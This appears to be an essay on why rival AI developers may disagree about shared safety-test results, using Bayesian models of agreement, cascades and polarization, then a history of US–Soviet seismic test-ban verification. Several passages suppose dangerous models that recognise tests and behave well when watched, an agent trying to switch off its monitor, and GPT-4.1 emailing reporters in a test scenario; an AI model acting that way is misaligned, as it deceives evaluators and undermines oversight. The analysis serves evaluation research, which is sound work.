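Insincerity is another obstacle, because a company may not believe the estimate it states. People also seem to distrust each other's judgement more than they should. In an experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012), participants kept disagreeing even after they had enough information to agree. They gave too little weight to evidence they inferred from other people's choices, but not to evidence they saw directly. This suggests that a test transcript would change a rival's view more than a stated estimate would, even if an ideal reasoner could learn just as much from the estimate.

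Real people also can't do the calculations. Aaronson's method for letting limited reasoners imitate ideal ones takes time that grows exponentially as the required accuracy rises, and Aaronson calls it impractical. Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) covers two people who share a prior and want to reason perfectly but can't. If they accept a few easily checked rules of consistency, they can keep disagreeing about a fact only if they also disagree about how large someone's average error is. That average is the same in every possible world, so private information about the world has no bearing on it. In that case A and B are arguing about which of them reasons better, and swapping more test results won't settle the argument.

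### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Even when exchanging estimates works, it guarantees only that people agree. Suppose A gives a model an obvious safety test and B gives it a disguised one. Each test is independently as likely to come out well as badly, and the model is dangerous exactly when the results differ, because that means it behaves differently when it knows someone is watching. A sees a good result and B sees a bad one, so each puts the probability of danger at 50%. They can repeat that estimate forever, in agreement and with common knowledge of each other's figures. If they had exchanged their test results, they would have known at once that the model was dangerous. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in their framework, but the example is a reason to share findings as well as estimates.

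Developers can also agree too readily by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose an outside tester gives A and B the same alarming result, with a likelihood ratio of 3. B hears that A has become more worried, doesn't realise why, and treats A's reaction as new evidence of the same strength. A then notices B's growing concern and does the same. After each has counted the result five times, A is at 98% and B is at 71%. Five independent results would have justified those figures, but the single result justified only 43% and 3%.

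Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of how beliefs spread through groups, explains that simple models in which people average their neighbours' opinions build in this mistake. These models also give extra weight to whoever has the most connections. Suppose four developers each talk only to one shared evaluator, and in every round each party averages its own opinion equally with those it hears. The evaluator's initial opinion gets 38% of the weight in the final consensus, while each developer's gets 15%. Laboratory experiments have found a similar bias towards well-connected people. The extra weight helps if the evaluator is the most reliable of the five, but it also spreads the evaluator's mistakes to everyone. SecureBio, whose biological tests several developers relied on, is in a somewhat similar position.

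Information cascades can mislead people who reason perfectly. In Zollman's example, a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people say red, and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out the fourth person's draw, or outweighs it if all three were red. The fourth person should therefore say red, as should later people with the same draw, so the group never learns that they drew mostly blue.

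Suppose the bag is either 60% red or 60% blue, and people return their marbles after each turn. If the bag is mostly blue, the first five people will still all say red about 13% of the time. After that, even someone who draws three blue marbles should say red, so the group stays wrong however many people join it. If a hundred people showed one another their marbles instead, they would almost never get it wrong.

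Cascades happen because people see one another's decisions without the evidence behind them. The three warnings about biological weapons in 2025 don't fit that pattern well, because each company also published its own test results. Developers could guard against cascades by each writing down an estimate before hearing anyone else's.

### When a connected group settles too soon

Sharing the evidence itself can also cause problems. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated a small community of researchers choosing between a familiar treatment that works half the time and a new one that is very slightly better. Each researcher uses whichever treatment currently looks better, sees how the patients do, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. The researchers learn more about the new treatment only if someone uses it.

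Zollman compared groups of three to ten researchers. When everyone saw everyone's results, the group agreed sooner but more often settled on the worse treatment. If the new treatment had an unlucky run of results, the whole group saw it at once and gave up on the treatment, so no new evidence arrived to correct the mistake. When researchers sat in a ring and saw only their neighbours' results, somebody usually kept trying the new treatment long enough for the others to learn that it was better.

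Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*) repeated the simulations under a much wider range of conditions, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. They found that the ring has an advantage only when learning is especially hard, which requires a small group, little data collected by each researcher at a time, and treatments that are almost equally good. Zollman's new treatment worked 50.1% of the time, so in nearly half of all 1,000-patient trials it would succeed fewer than 500 times. A treatment that worked 60% of the time would almost never look worse than the old one. They also found that when the question is easier, cutting connections only slows everyone down.

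In safety testing, the equivalent of the abandoned treatment is a kind of test that nobody runs any more. Suppose one developer tries a new way of catching models that hide their intentions, gets a disappointing result by bad luck and tells the others. If they all drop the method, none will discover that it works. Some of the conditions that make this likely apply here, since there are only a few leading developers and their trials can be as small as Anthropic's on planning a biological attack. Cybersecurity is less vulnerable because its tests give clearer results. Even where the conditions apply, Rosenstock and colleagues' results support running larger trials rather than sharing less, and developers already have enough reasons to withhold information.

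The greater danger for developers that use the same tests is that they agree because they share a blind spot. Suppose four of them run one shared test on similar models and all get a reassuring result, which on its own justifies a likelihood ratio of one third. If the test is flawed, the three repeats add nothing, and A's estimate should fall from 20% to 7.7%. But if the four results are treated as independent, A's estimate falls to 0.3% and B's to about 0.01%, leaving them less than a third of a percentage point apart. They would nearly agree, because A had given up a fear that was still mostly justified.

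This error was less likely in the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies used different tests. Two methods with different weaknesses are less likely to produce the same false result, so the findings that matched deserve more weight than matching results from one test run twice.

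## Why the same evidence can push believers apart

Now suppose A and B both put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 10%, but they disagree about the safety test it takes. Both then see the model pass.

Suppose A and B both think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the model then passes a safety test. Both expect a safe model to pass 95% of the time. B thinks a dangerous model would pass 30% of the time, so B's estimate falls to 3.4%. A thinks dangerous models usually recognise tests and behave well in them, and would pass 90% of the time, so A's estimate falls only to 9.5%.

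A might even find a spotless record suspicious, reasoning that safe models make careless mistakes and a model hiding something avoids them. If A thinks a dangerous model would get a spotless result 90% of the time and a safe one only 70%, that result raises A's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to 12.5%.

A and B began in complete agreement and saw the same evidence, but their estimates now differ almost fourfold. Both did the arithmetic correctly. Neither view of the test is absurd as long as nobody knows how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

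### The second question behind the first

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when the same evidence can move rational people in opposite directions. It can't do so if two people are judging a single claim and agree how probable each result is when the claim is true and when it is false. They then have the same likelihood ratio, whatever their priors, so any result moves them in the same direction.

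The same result can push two people's beliefs apart when it also depends on a second fact that they disagree about. In an example from Jern and colleagues, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is.

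A and B could be in the same position. Suppose they agree on every pass rate in this invented table:

| | Models recognise the test | Models don't recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model | 90% | 30% |
| Safe model | 70% | 95% |

A safe model might do worse on a test it recognises, because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A thinks it 90% likely that models recognise tests of this kind, and B thinks it 10% likely. Both start with a 10% estimate of the danger. One pass raises A's estimate to 11.4% and lowers B's to 4.1%. If the model goes on to pass ten independent tests in a row, A's estimate rises to 29% and B's falls to 0.7%.

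Learning whether models recognise the tests would end the dispute. After one pass, both sides would be at 12.5% if models do recognise them and at 3.4% if they don't. A study of recognition would do more for agreement than the next nine passes.

Jern and colleagues use the same idea to explain a 1991 study in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a breakdown that operators had safely contained. Both groups became surer of their views. Supporters may have thought that breakdowns are inevitable and a safe plant contains them, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant doesn't break down. Two AI companies could disagree in the same way about an agent that tries to switch off its monitor and gets caught.

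To see how unusual such cases are, Jern and colleagues generated probability tables at random, with 20,000 trials for each of several set-ups. The two simulated people moved apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, so divergence is uncommon but doesn't require carefully chosen numbers.

People can also move apart on two questions at once while agreeing exactly about what the evidence means, as Danenberg (2025) shows in *Bayesian Polarization*. Here is one of Danenberg's examples with AI risks substituted for political issues. An optimist and a pessimist are considering whether misuse is a serious danger and whether loss of control is. They start with these beliefs:

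| | Neither is serious | Only one is serious | Both are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Pessimist | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |

The optimist therefore gives each danger a 37.5% chance of being serious, and the pessimist gives each 62.5%. A study then convinces both that either both dangers are serious or neither is, without showing which. This rules out the middle column, so the optimist's estimate for each danger falls to 25% and the pessimist's rises to 75%. Research that traces misuse and loss of control to a common cause could have this effect on two companies.

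### When unlimited data doesn't help

In the recognition example, enough passes would eventually make A almost certain that the model is safe. After a hundred in a row, A's probability that it is dangerous would fall to about 0.4%, because even a dangerous model that recognises the tests should have failed a few by then. This happens only because A and B are certain of the pass rates in the table.

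Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, ask what happens when people are slightly unsure how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. They first point out that being certain of these probabilities has a strange consequence. Suppose someone is sure that tests will raise an alarm 76% of the time if a training method is dangerous and 24% of the time if it is safe. If the actual rate settles at 60%, this person becomes certain that the method is dangerous and, even after millions of tests, blames the gap between 60% and 76% on chance.

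A and B now have some doubt, as in the paper's main example. A is 99% sure that the rate will be within half a percentage point of 76% if the method is dangerous, and within half a point of 24% if it is safe. B is also 99% sure, but expects 74% and 26%, with the same margin. Each leaves a 1% chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case any rate is as likely for a dangerous method as for a safe one. Both initially think there is a 10% chance that the method is dangerous.

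If the rate settles at 76%, A's estimate rises to 99.9%. B expected 74% or 26%, so B concludes that the tests are uninformative and keeps its estimate at 10%. If the rate settles at 74%, the reverse happens. Before the tests begin, each is 99% sure that it will learn the truth and almost as sure that the other will not.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any model in which people are certain about the test, some vanishingly small doubt about it is enough to produce lasting disagreement. This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, whose theorem concerns forecasts of future observations. A and B will agree that 76% of future tests will raise an alarm but disagree about what the alarms mean.

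It can be reasonable to see more alarms and not become more worried. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be close to proof, but if the inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would start to suspect their instruments. A safety test that flagged every model, including ones too weak to hurt anybody, would lose credibility in the same way.

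Two further results make this less worrying. First, people still end up agreeing if they think large surprises are extremely unlikely, as under a normal distribution, because a surprising rate then points strongly to whichever answer is nearer. If they think large surprises are only fairly unlikely, as under a Pareto distribution, they start to doubt the test. Second, when doubts are small, beliefs stay close for a long time before they separate, because a moderate amount of data gives only a coarse picture that both people read alike. But doubts about AI safety tests aren't small. Someone who can't say whether a dangerous model would pass 30% or 90% of the time may never reach that period of agreement.

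### Unclear results that people remember as clear

A and B have reasoned perfectly so far. In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) study people who make one mistake. When a result is ambiguous, these people use their current view to decide what it probably means, then remember that decision and forget that the result was ambiguous.

In the paper's example, a clear result is right two-thirds of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2 or one half. Half of all results are ambiguous and carry no information. One person starts at 75% and the other at 25%, and both see the same seven results:

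| Result | First person (starts at 75%) | Second person (starts at 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 86% | 40% |
| Unclear | 92% | 25% |
| Unclear | 96% | 14% |
| Reassuring | 92% | 8% |
| Alarming | 96% | 14% |
| Unclear | 98% | 8% |
| Alarming | 99% | 14% |

Three of the clear results were alarming and one was reassuring. If both people had set the ambiguous results aside, they would have finished at 92% and 57%. Instead they finished at 99% and 14%, because each counted their own opinion as three extra pieces of evidence. With clear results of this quality, two such people can become permanently certain of opposite answers whenever more than a quarter of the results are ambiguous. As that share approaches 100%, so does the chance of this happening.

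Fryer and colleagues show that interpreting unclear results this way is close to the best approach available for someone who cares mainly about getting the present decision right. A company deciding whether to release a model next week is in roughly that position, and has to treat an unclear result as either alarming or reassuring. The harm comes later, when people remember the decision as a finding. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having reached its biological threshold without definitive evidence that it had. An employee who later recalls only the classification will remember a precaution as an alarming result, while a sceptic at another company who recalls only the missing evidence will remember the same episode as reassuring.

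People who keep the original results don't have this problem. In the model, anyone who remembers which results were ambiguous eventually learns the truth, so it matters whether companies exchange transcripts or only verdicts. (Fryer and colleagues also found, in an experiment with 608 people, that participants' prior views coloured their reading of research summaries.)

### Distrust of people who disagree

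Rivals may also doubt that the evidence was produced honestly or competently. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) discusses a long dispute among doctors about whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each side discounts the other's evidence.

O'Connor and Weatherall adapted Zollman's simulation of researchers choosing between an old treatment and a slightly better new one. The researchers honestly share all their results with one another. The one change is that researchers trust a colleague's data less the further the colleague's opinion is from their own, and ignore the data completely beyond a certain distance.

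Without this distrust, every simulation run ended in agreement, usually on the better treatment. With it, 50% of runs ended in two lasting camps, 40% in agreement on the better treatment, and 10% in agreement on the worse one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn that these percentages depend on the settings they chose.

In one example, one researcher is 60% confident in the new treatment and another is 30% confident. The first tries it ten times, succeeds seven times and moves to 88%. The second gives the result less weight because the two disagree by 30 points, and moves only to 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but they are now 43 points apart, so the second will discount the next result even more. At this level of distrust, the second will ignore the first's results entirely if the gap reaches 50 points. With milder distrust, everyone still agrees in the end, but it takes two or three times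 as long.

For AI developers, this suggests that sharing findings works best between companies that already roughly agree. Anthropic's findings would count for more at OpenAI than at a company whose leaders consider the danger remote, though that company's views have the most room to change. Sceptics in the simulation also never try the new treatment, so they depend on people they distrust for evidence about it. Similarly, a company that thinks loss of control is far-fetched has little reason to pay for tests of it.

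Researchers in the model do trust their own data completely. A sceptical company might therefore learn more by running its own tests on a rival's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, than by reading the rival's report. O'Connor and Weatherall propose another remedy, a neutral group whose views are not too far from either side's. Suppose one company thinks there is a 75% chance that some test reveals a real danger, another thinks the chance is 5%, and each ignores anyone whose estimate differs from its own by 50 points or more. They will ignore each other, but both will give some weight to an evaluator at 40%.

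The model measures disagreement in percentage points, so executives who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and 1% would hardly distrust each other. It fits narrower questions better, such as whether scheming in a test predicts scheming in use, on which informed people could easily be 60 points apart. Rivals also disagree about more than one question, and *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) describes a version of the model in which people hold several beliefs and base their trust on all of them. In that version, a disagreement over regulation could reduce a company's trust in a rival's biology results.

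Some distrust is useful. O'Connor and Weatherall cite the research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954, which selectively shared misleading results about smoking. In simulations with such a biased source, a community does better if its members can learn to ignore it. Some distrust of AI companies is also useful, because they have products to sell.

These simulations show that distrust alone could split honest researchers, but not that it has done so in any particular case. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), which studies a related model, calls this a "how-possibly" result.

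### Can these models excuse anything?

A critic could object that if A can choose any pass rates for dangerous and safe models, A can draw any conclusion from any result and call it rational. Fryer and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they write that no experiment can really refute Bayesian updating because the participants might have had some richer set of beliefs that justified whatever they did.

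The objection is right about pass rates that people supply after seeing the result, because someone who wants to stay worried after a pass can always find figures that allow it. But if people state the figures beforehand and a pass would raise their estimate of the danger, a failure must lower it. A's suspicious figures were a 90% pass rate for a dangerous model and 70% for a safe one. A dangerous model would then fail less often than a safe one, so a pass would raise A's estimate from 10% to 12.5% and a failure would lower it to 3.6%. A expects a pass 72% of the time and a failure 28% of the time, and the average of the two new estimates, weighted by those chances, is the original 10%.

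This holds for any standard Bayesian, as Dorst stresses in *Rational Polarization* (2023). Whatever their background beliefs and whomever they trust, such people can't predict which way new evidence will move them. An executive who knows in advance that the next safety report will be alarming, whatever its contents, isn't updating in this way. A can consistently be alarmed by both a spotless record and a serious failure, but only if something else, such as a few careless slips, would be reassuring. (Dorst believes that people's views often do move in predictable directions, and argues that a broader account of rationality could allow this.)

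Experimenters can also choose the figures people see. Jern and colleagues asked 417 people to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases, which fell into two classes. Everyone saw a chart of how common each disease was, followed by two conflicting test results. Among participants who first had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43% became surer of the original diagnosis when the results should have made an ideal reasoner surer, compared with 22% in a control group. Among those who didn't have to say, the most common response was to become less sure.

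In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 people and told them the test was right 70% of the time. Again, a larger share of people became more confident than in the control group (45% against 31%), but the average change in confidence was about the same in both groups. People polarised less than ideal reasoners would have. A computer model that could consider only two hypotheses at a time matched their answers best.

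So the theory rules some things out, and people don't seem to do everything it allows. But it can't show that a particular executive who dismisses a particular result is being reasonable. Jern and colleagues claim only that their explanations of earlier studies are plausible.

### Agreeing beforehand what a result would mean

The most direct remedy is for A and B to write down, before the test, how often they think a dangerous model and a safe model would pass. They would then discover that they disagree about the test before either has a result to defend. They could look for a test they agree about, or settle on joint figures. If they settled on 60% for a dangerous model and 90% for a safe one, a pass would lower both their estimates of the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 6.9%. The same result could no longer move them in opposite directions, though they would still disagree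 if they started from different priors.

Without this step, a worried company and a relaxed one could both welcome an exchange of test results, each expecting the results to persuade the other. In an experiment reported in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs* (Agranov and Detkova, 2025), participants expected any new information to bring others closer to their own view.

The agreement should also cover unexpected or unclear results. The example from Acemoglu and colleagues suggests that each side should state what would make it stop trusting the test, such as an alarm rate neither side expected. The one from Fryer and colleagues suggests that "unclear" should be a permitted verdict and that the record should keep it. After its 2025 trial on planning a biological attack, Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 even though the result fell within its own limit. A rival that had agreed to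 the same limit could reasonably have asked what the agreement was for. A joint rule would need to specify how to treat a result whose margin of error crosses the limit.

Sometimes A and B could measure the pass rates instead of negotiating them. Developers could train 20 models to have a hidden harmful habit, mix them with 20 ordinary ones, and give all 40 to testers who don't know which are which. B's 30% would look about right if 6 of the 20 faulty models passed, and A's 90% would if 18 passed. The ordinary models would show whether safe models make as many careless mistakes as A thinks.

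A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so A would have some grounds for resisting a result in B's favour. But A would have to say how much easier. If 30% of planted faults went undetected and A thought natural ones would go undetected twice as often, A's estimate after a clean test would fall to 6.6% instead of 9.5%. It would still be well above B's, but the remaining dispute would be about one number.

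Both sides could design the scenarios for tests of how a model tends to behave. A would look for clues that let a model recognise the test, and B would look for hints that push it to misbehave. They might object to the same details. In the drought scenario where GPT-4.1 emailed reporters, B could complain that the file of press contacts invited the email, and A could complain that it revealed the scenario was a test. Deleting the file would address both objections.

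When A and B design a scenario together, each may remove whatever might embarrass it, until the scenario is so bland that any model would pass. They can check for this by testing models with deliberately planted faults. If those models pass too, A and B can't learn anything from the test.

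## Shared seismic data and the nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1990

American and Soviet scientists tried to agree on how to identify a nuclear test in 1958, when their governments were considering a ban on nuclear explosions. Each government wanted to know whether it could catch the other cheating. Explosions in the air or the ocean were fairly easy to detect. A deeply buried explosion lets no radioactive debris escape, so the only sign that reaches another country is a tremor, and earthquakes cause thousands of similar tremors every year.

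An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive, called the P-wave, should push the ground upwards at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations record a downward movement first. In 1958 the direction of this "first motion" was the only accepted way to tell explosions from earthquakes.

The method works less well for small events, because background noise hides the first movement. The scientists therefore had to work out how small an explosion they could identify. They measured explosions in kilotons, each equal to 1,000 tons of TNT (the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons). Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so lowering the size limit meant many more suspicious events. Inspectors might have to visit the sites, and the Soviet government feared that they would spy. The scientists'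 estimate therefore affected how many foreign inspectors would enter the Soviet Union.

### The Conference of Experts

In April 1958 President Eisenhower wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), on monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty, explains that the Soviets took this to mean that a ban was coming and scientists would work out the details, while the Americans meant that scientists would find out whether a ban was possible.

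Scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 for the Conference of Experts. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet delegation, proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts.

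William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise, and the conference recommended a version of it with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. The experts expected this network to identify at least 90% of underground events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, leaving 20 to 100 a year that might need inspection. The network would identify only a small percentage of one-kiloton events.

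The Soviets gave way several times when they saw better evidence. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, by Scoville, a CIA scientist who was in Geneva, reports that they first claimed on theoretical grounds that instruments could pick up the sound of explosions in the air from very far away. Three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 recordings of real tests and found that the distances were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the shorter distances with minor changes. They also agreed, after resisting for weeks, to the use of aircraft to collect radioactive debris, and accepted 15 to 20 manned posts on their own territory and the principle of inspecting suspicious sites.

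Many American delegates had arrived believing the Soviets wanted a weak system so that they could test in secret while the West stopped. Scoville reports that every Western representative who discussed this with him had changed their mind by the end. The Soviets had pressed for a system that could detect one-kiloton tests, a strange choice for a government planning to cheat. Scoville predicted that they would openly abandon an agreement rather than risk exposure. They did something like that in August 1961, when they ended a voluntary pause in testing and began their largest series of tests, which they had obviously been preparing for some time.

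Critics at home were less impressed. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons development, complained that the conference had not discussed deliberate evasion.

### New data from one side

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests. The signals were only about 60% as strong as seismologists had expected from the Rainier test, and the first motion was harder to see. American seismologists concluded that the conference's statements about five-kiloton explosions were more accurate for 20-kiloton ones.

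According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, officials met on 30 December 1958 to decide how to present the seismic data to the Soviets. James Wadsworth, the chief negotiator, expected the Soviets to be suspicious at first but thought they would probably accept the data if the Americans approached them properly. Christian Herter, the Acting Secretary of State, wanted to tell the Soviets before the press, because telling the press first would cast doubt on American motives. Wadsworth told the Soviet delegation about the data on 5 January 1959.

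The Soviets refused for months to consider the data. They had not yet carried out an underground nuclear explosion, so they had no measurements of their own to compare it with. The findings also suited American officials who wanted a narrower treaty. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, was already proposing to ban only atmospheric tests as a first step. A Soviet official who expected the Americans to report a technical obstacle whether or not one existed would have had little reason to take the findings as evidence of a real one.

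The Soviets formally objected that the Americans had used a seismograph called the Benioff instead of one that met the specification the conference's experts had agreed on. As Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, James Fisk, who led the American scientists, replied that no existing instrument, Soviet or otherwise, met that specification.

### A bomb in a large cavity

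In 1959 the RAND Corporation physicist Albert Latter presented a theory of how to hide a nuclear test. RAND was a research organisation that advised the US military. If a country set off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the theory went, the walls would spring back without crushing, and the seismic signal could be as much as 300 times weaker. An explosion of several hundred kilotons could then produce the same signal as one of about one kiloton.

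Latter opposed a test ban, but Hans Bethe, a leading supporter of one, also argued in Geneva that the theory was correct. Bethe later wrote that the Russians seemed stunned, because the idea "implied that we considered the Russians capable of cheating" on a massive scale. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways of getting around it.

Policy views did affect what people thought about the practical difficulties. Harold Brown, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, wanted to resume testing. In *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*, sent to the head of the Atomic Energy Commission in December 1959, he estimated that a hole big enough for a 75-kiloton test would take as little as two years and cost less than $20 million, with a crew of two for most of the work. The seismologist Frank Press, a fellow delegate, favoured a limited treaty. In *Scientific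 Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban*, he estimated that a hole big enough for only five kilotons would take about two years, cost $5 million to $20 million and need a large workforce that would be hard to hide from spies. When the Americans tried to prepare a much smaller cavity in the 1960s, they spent more than the planned $3.2 million before starting construction.

Small chemical explosions in March 1960 generally supported the theory but suggested that muffling would reduce the seismic signal by much less than 300-fold. In May 1960 Soviet scientists agreed to a joint programme of research on detection but refused to include muffling tests, arguing that it was immoral to look for better ways of hiding explosions. Press replied that any treaty would be in doubt until both sides understood the method. The Soviet government then disowned its scientists' statements about joining the programme,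 according to a later State Department memorandum.

### The talks of late 1959

The Soviets finally agreed to discuss the October 1958 data in November 1959. The two delegations spent weeks on the same recordings and came to opposite conclusions:

| Question | American answer | Soviet answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the Benioff seismograph good enough? | Yes, the best available | No, it distorted the signals |
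| Magnitude of Blanca, a test of about 20 kilotons | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Earthquakes a year at least that strong | 25,000 | 3,000 |

Much of the gap came from which readings each side counted. Stations roughly 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres from an explosion lie in a "shadow zone", where layers deep in the Earth bend waves away and signals arrive weak. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out those stations and two in California with unusually low readings, which raised the average magnitude. The Americans kept every reading, and the statistician John Tukey told the Soviets that other statisticians would look at anyone using their method "in a very peculiar way".

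Each side then fitted a formula to its readings, with *M* for magnitude and *Y* for the explosion's size in kilotons:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons. They differ by only 0.12 at 20 kilotons but by 0.55 at one kiloton. The delegations therefore disagreed most about small explosions, where the data were worst. The political stakes were also highest there, because a lower magnitude meant that far more earthquakes were the same size as the explosion.

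Barth found that the scientists' positions split entirely by nationality, even though the Americans disagreed with one another about a ban. No Soviet scientist defended the Benioff seismograph and no American criticised it. The American instructions did not tell the scientists to stress disagreement. The official records contain no sign that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, but Brown reported that they accepted the large muffling effect in private conversation and denied it in formal sessions. The Soviets also proposed rules for choosing which events to inspect that would have classed every American underground explosion of 1958 as an earthquake.

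The meeting ended without agreement on any important technical point. Brown concluded from the Soviets' conduct that their scientists put politics first. He saw the deadlock as the best opportunity the United States might ever have to explain the limits of monitoring to the world and resume small underground tests. Fisk, who had faced the same delegation, agreed that it was under strict political instructions. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that December, he had little doubt that the Soviets genuinely wanted a treaty. Even with shared data, the two Americans disagreed about Soviet intentions.

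Later measurements did not fully support either side. By 1981 seismologists put a one-kiloton explosion in typical Nevada test rock at magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two formulas. The Americans were right that first motion was unreliable. But Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, had told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions, and by the early 1970s the accepted figure was about zero. By then seismologists had found a better method, which neither delegation had considered. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong P-waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as strong.

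In 1960 the Americans proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, without deciding how many kilotons that magnitude represented. A State Department message described this as a way "to bypass existing disagreements between US and Soviet scientists". The Soviets accepted the magnitude but wanted a pause in smaller tests too. The governments still had to agree on the number of inspections. By early 1963 the Americans wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered two or three. That year the two governments banned tests everywhere except underground.

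### Rock and the 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. They began observing it in 1976, although the US Senate had not approved it. Explosions of that size were easy to detect, but the Americans now had to estimate a Soviet explosion's yield, the energy it released, from its seismic magnitude.

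The United States estimated the size of Soviet tests with a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens P-waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan is colder and weakens them much less, so the formula overestimated explosions there. According to formulas that seismologists later published for the two sites, a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of about 6.1, the same as an explosion of about 470 kilotons in Nevada.

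There had been signs of this since 1960. That March the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and told the Americans that the waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton explosion like Rainier. Latter rejected the claim "because they have not given any confirmatory details". In 1965 the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, where the rock is also cold.

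In 1977 the scientific panel that advised the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting. But according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data supported, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. With half the correction, the formulas above would still put a legal 150-kiloton test at about 265 kilotons. From 1981 until 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

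Even a well-corrected estimate was uncertain by a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 might really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and a cheat could not know in advance which way the error would go. In June 1988 a congressional committee asked William Burns, head of the US arms control agency, to explain the charge of Soviet violations. He answered that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and that this was "why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". But a measurement that is equally likely under compliance and violation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence for either.

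Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that was working with Soviet scientists on test-ban monitoring, so the account is not neutral. But Congress's own researchers at the Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). They found that the readings from all the Soviet tests fell within the range expected if none had exceeded 150 kilotons.

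Under the treaty, each side was to give the other the yields of two explosions from each distinct part of its test sites, which would have let seismologists replace the borrowed formula with a local one. But the exchange depended on ratification, which some senators held up because they doubted the measurements. The two sides did not exchange the yields until June 1988.

### Stations in Kazakhstan and the Joint Verification Experiment

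Private scientists got instruments into the Soviet Union before the governments did. In May 1986 the NRDC signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that a team from three American universities set up the first of three stations near the Kazakhstan test site on 9 July. Until then, Western seismologists had depended on Soviet publications and on stations in Iran, Afghanistan and India for recordings from that region. Waves travelling to those stations crossed geologically active ground that could distort them.

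The Soviets paused their testing from August 1985 to February 1987, so the stations had no nuclear explosions to measure in their first months. Their installation showed that the Soviet government would allow foreign instruments next to its main test site, which it had resisted for decades. Nevertheless, in 1987 the White House rejected a congressional proposal for 12 official stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had "no hard data" from there.

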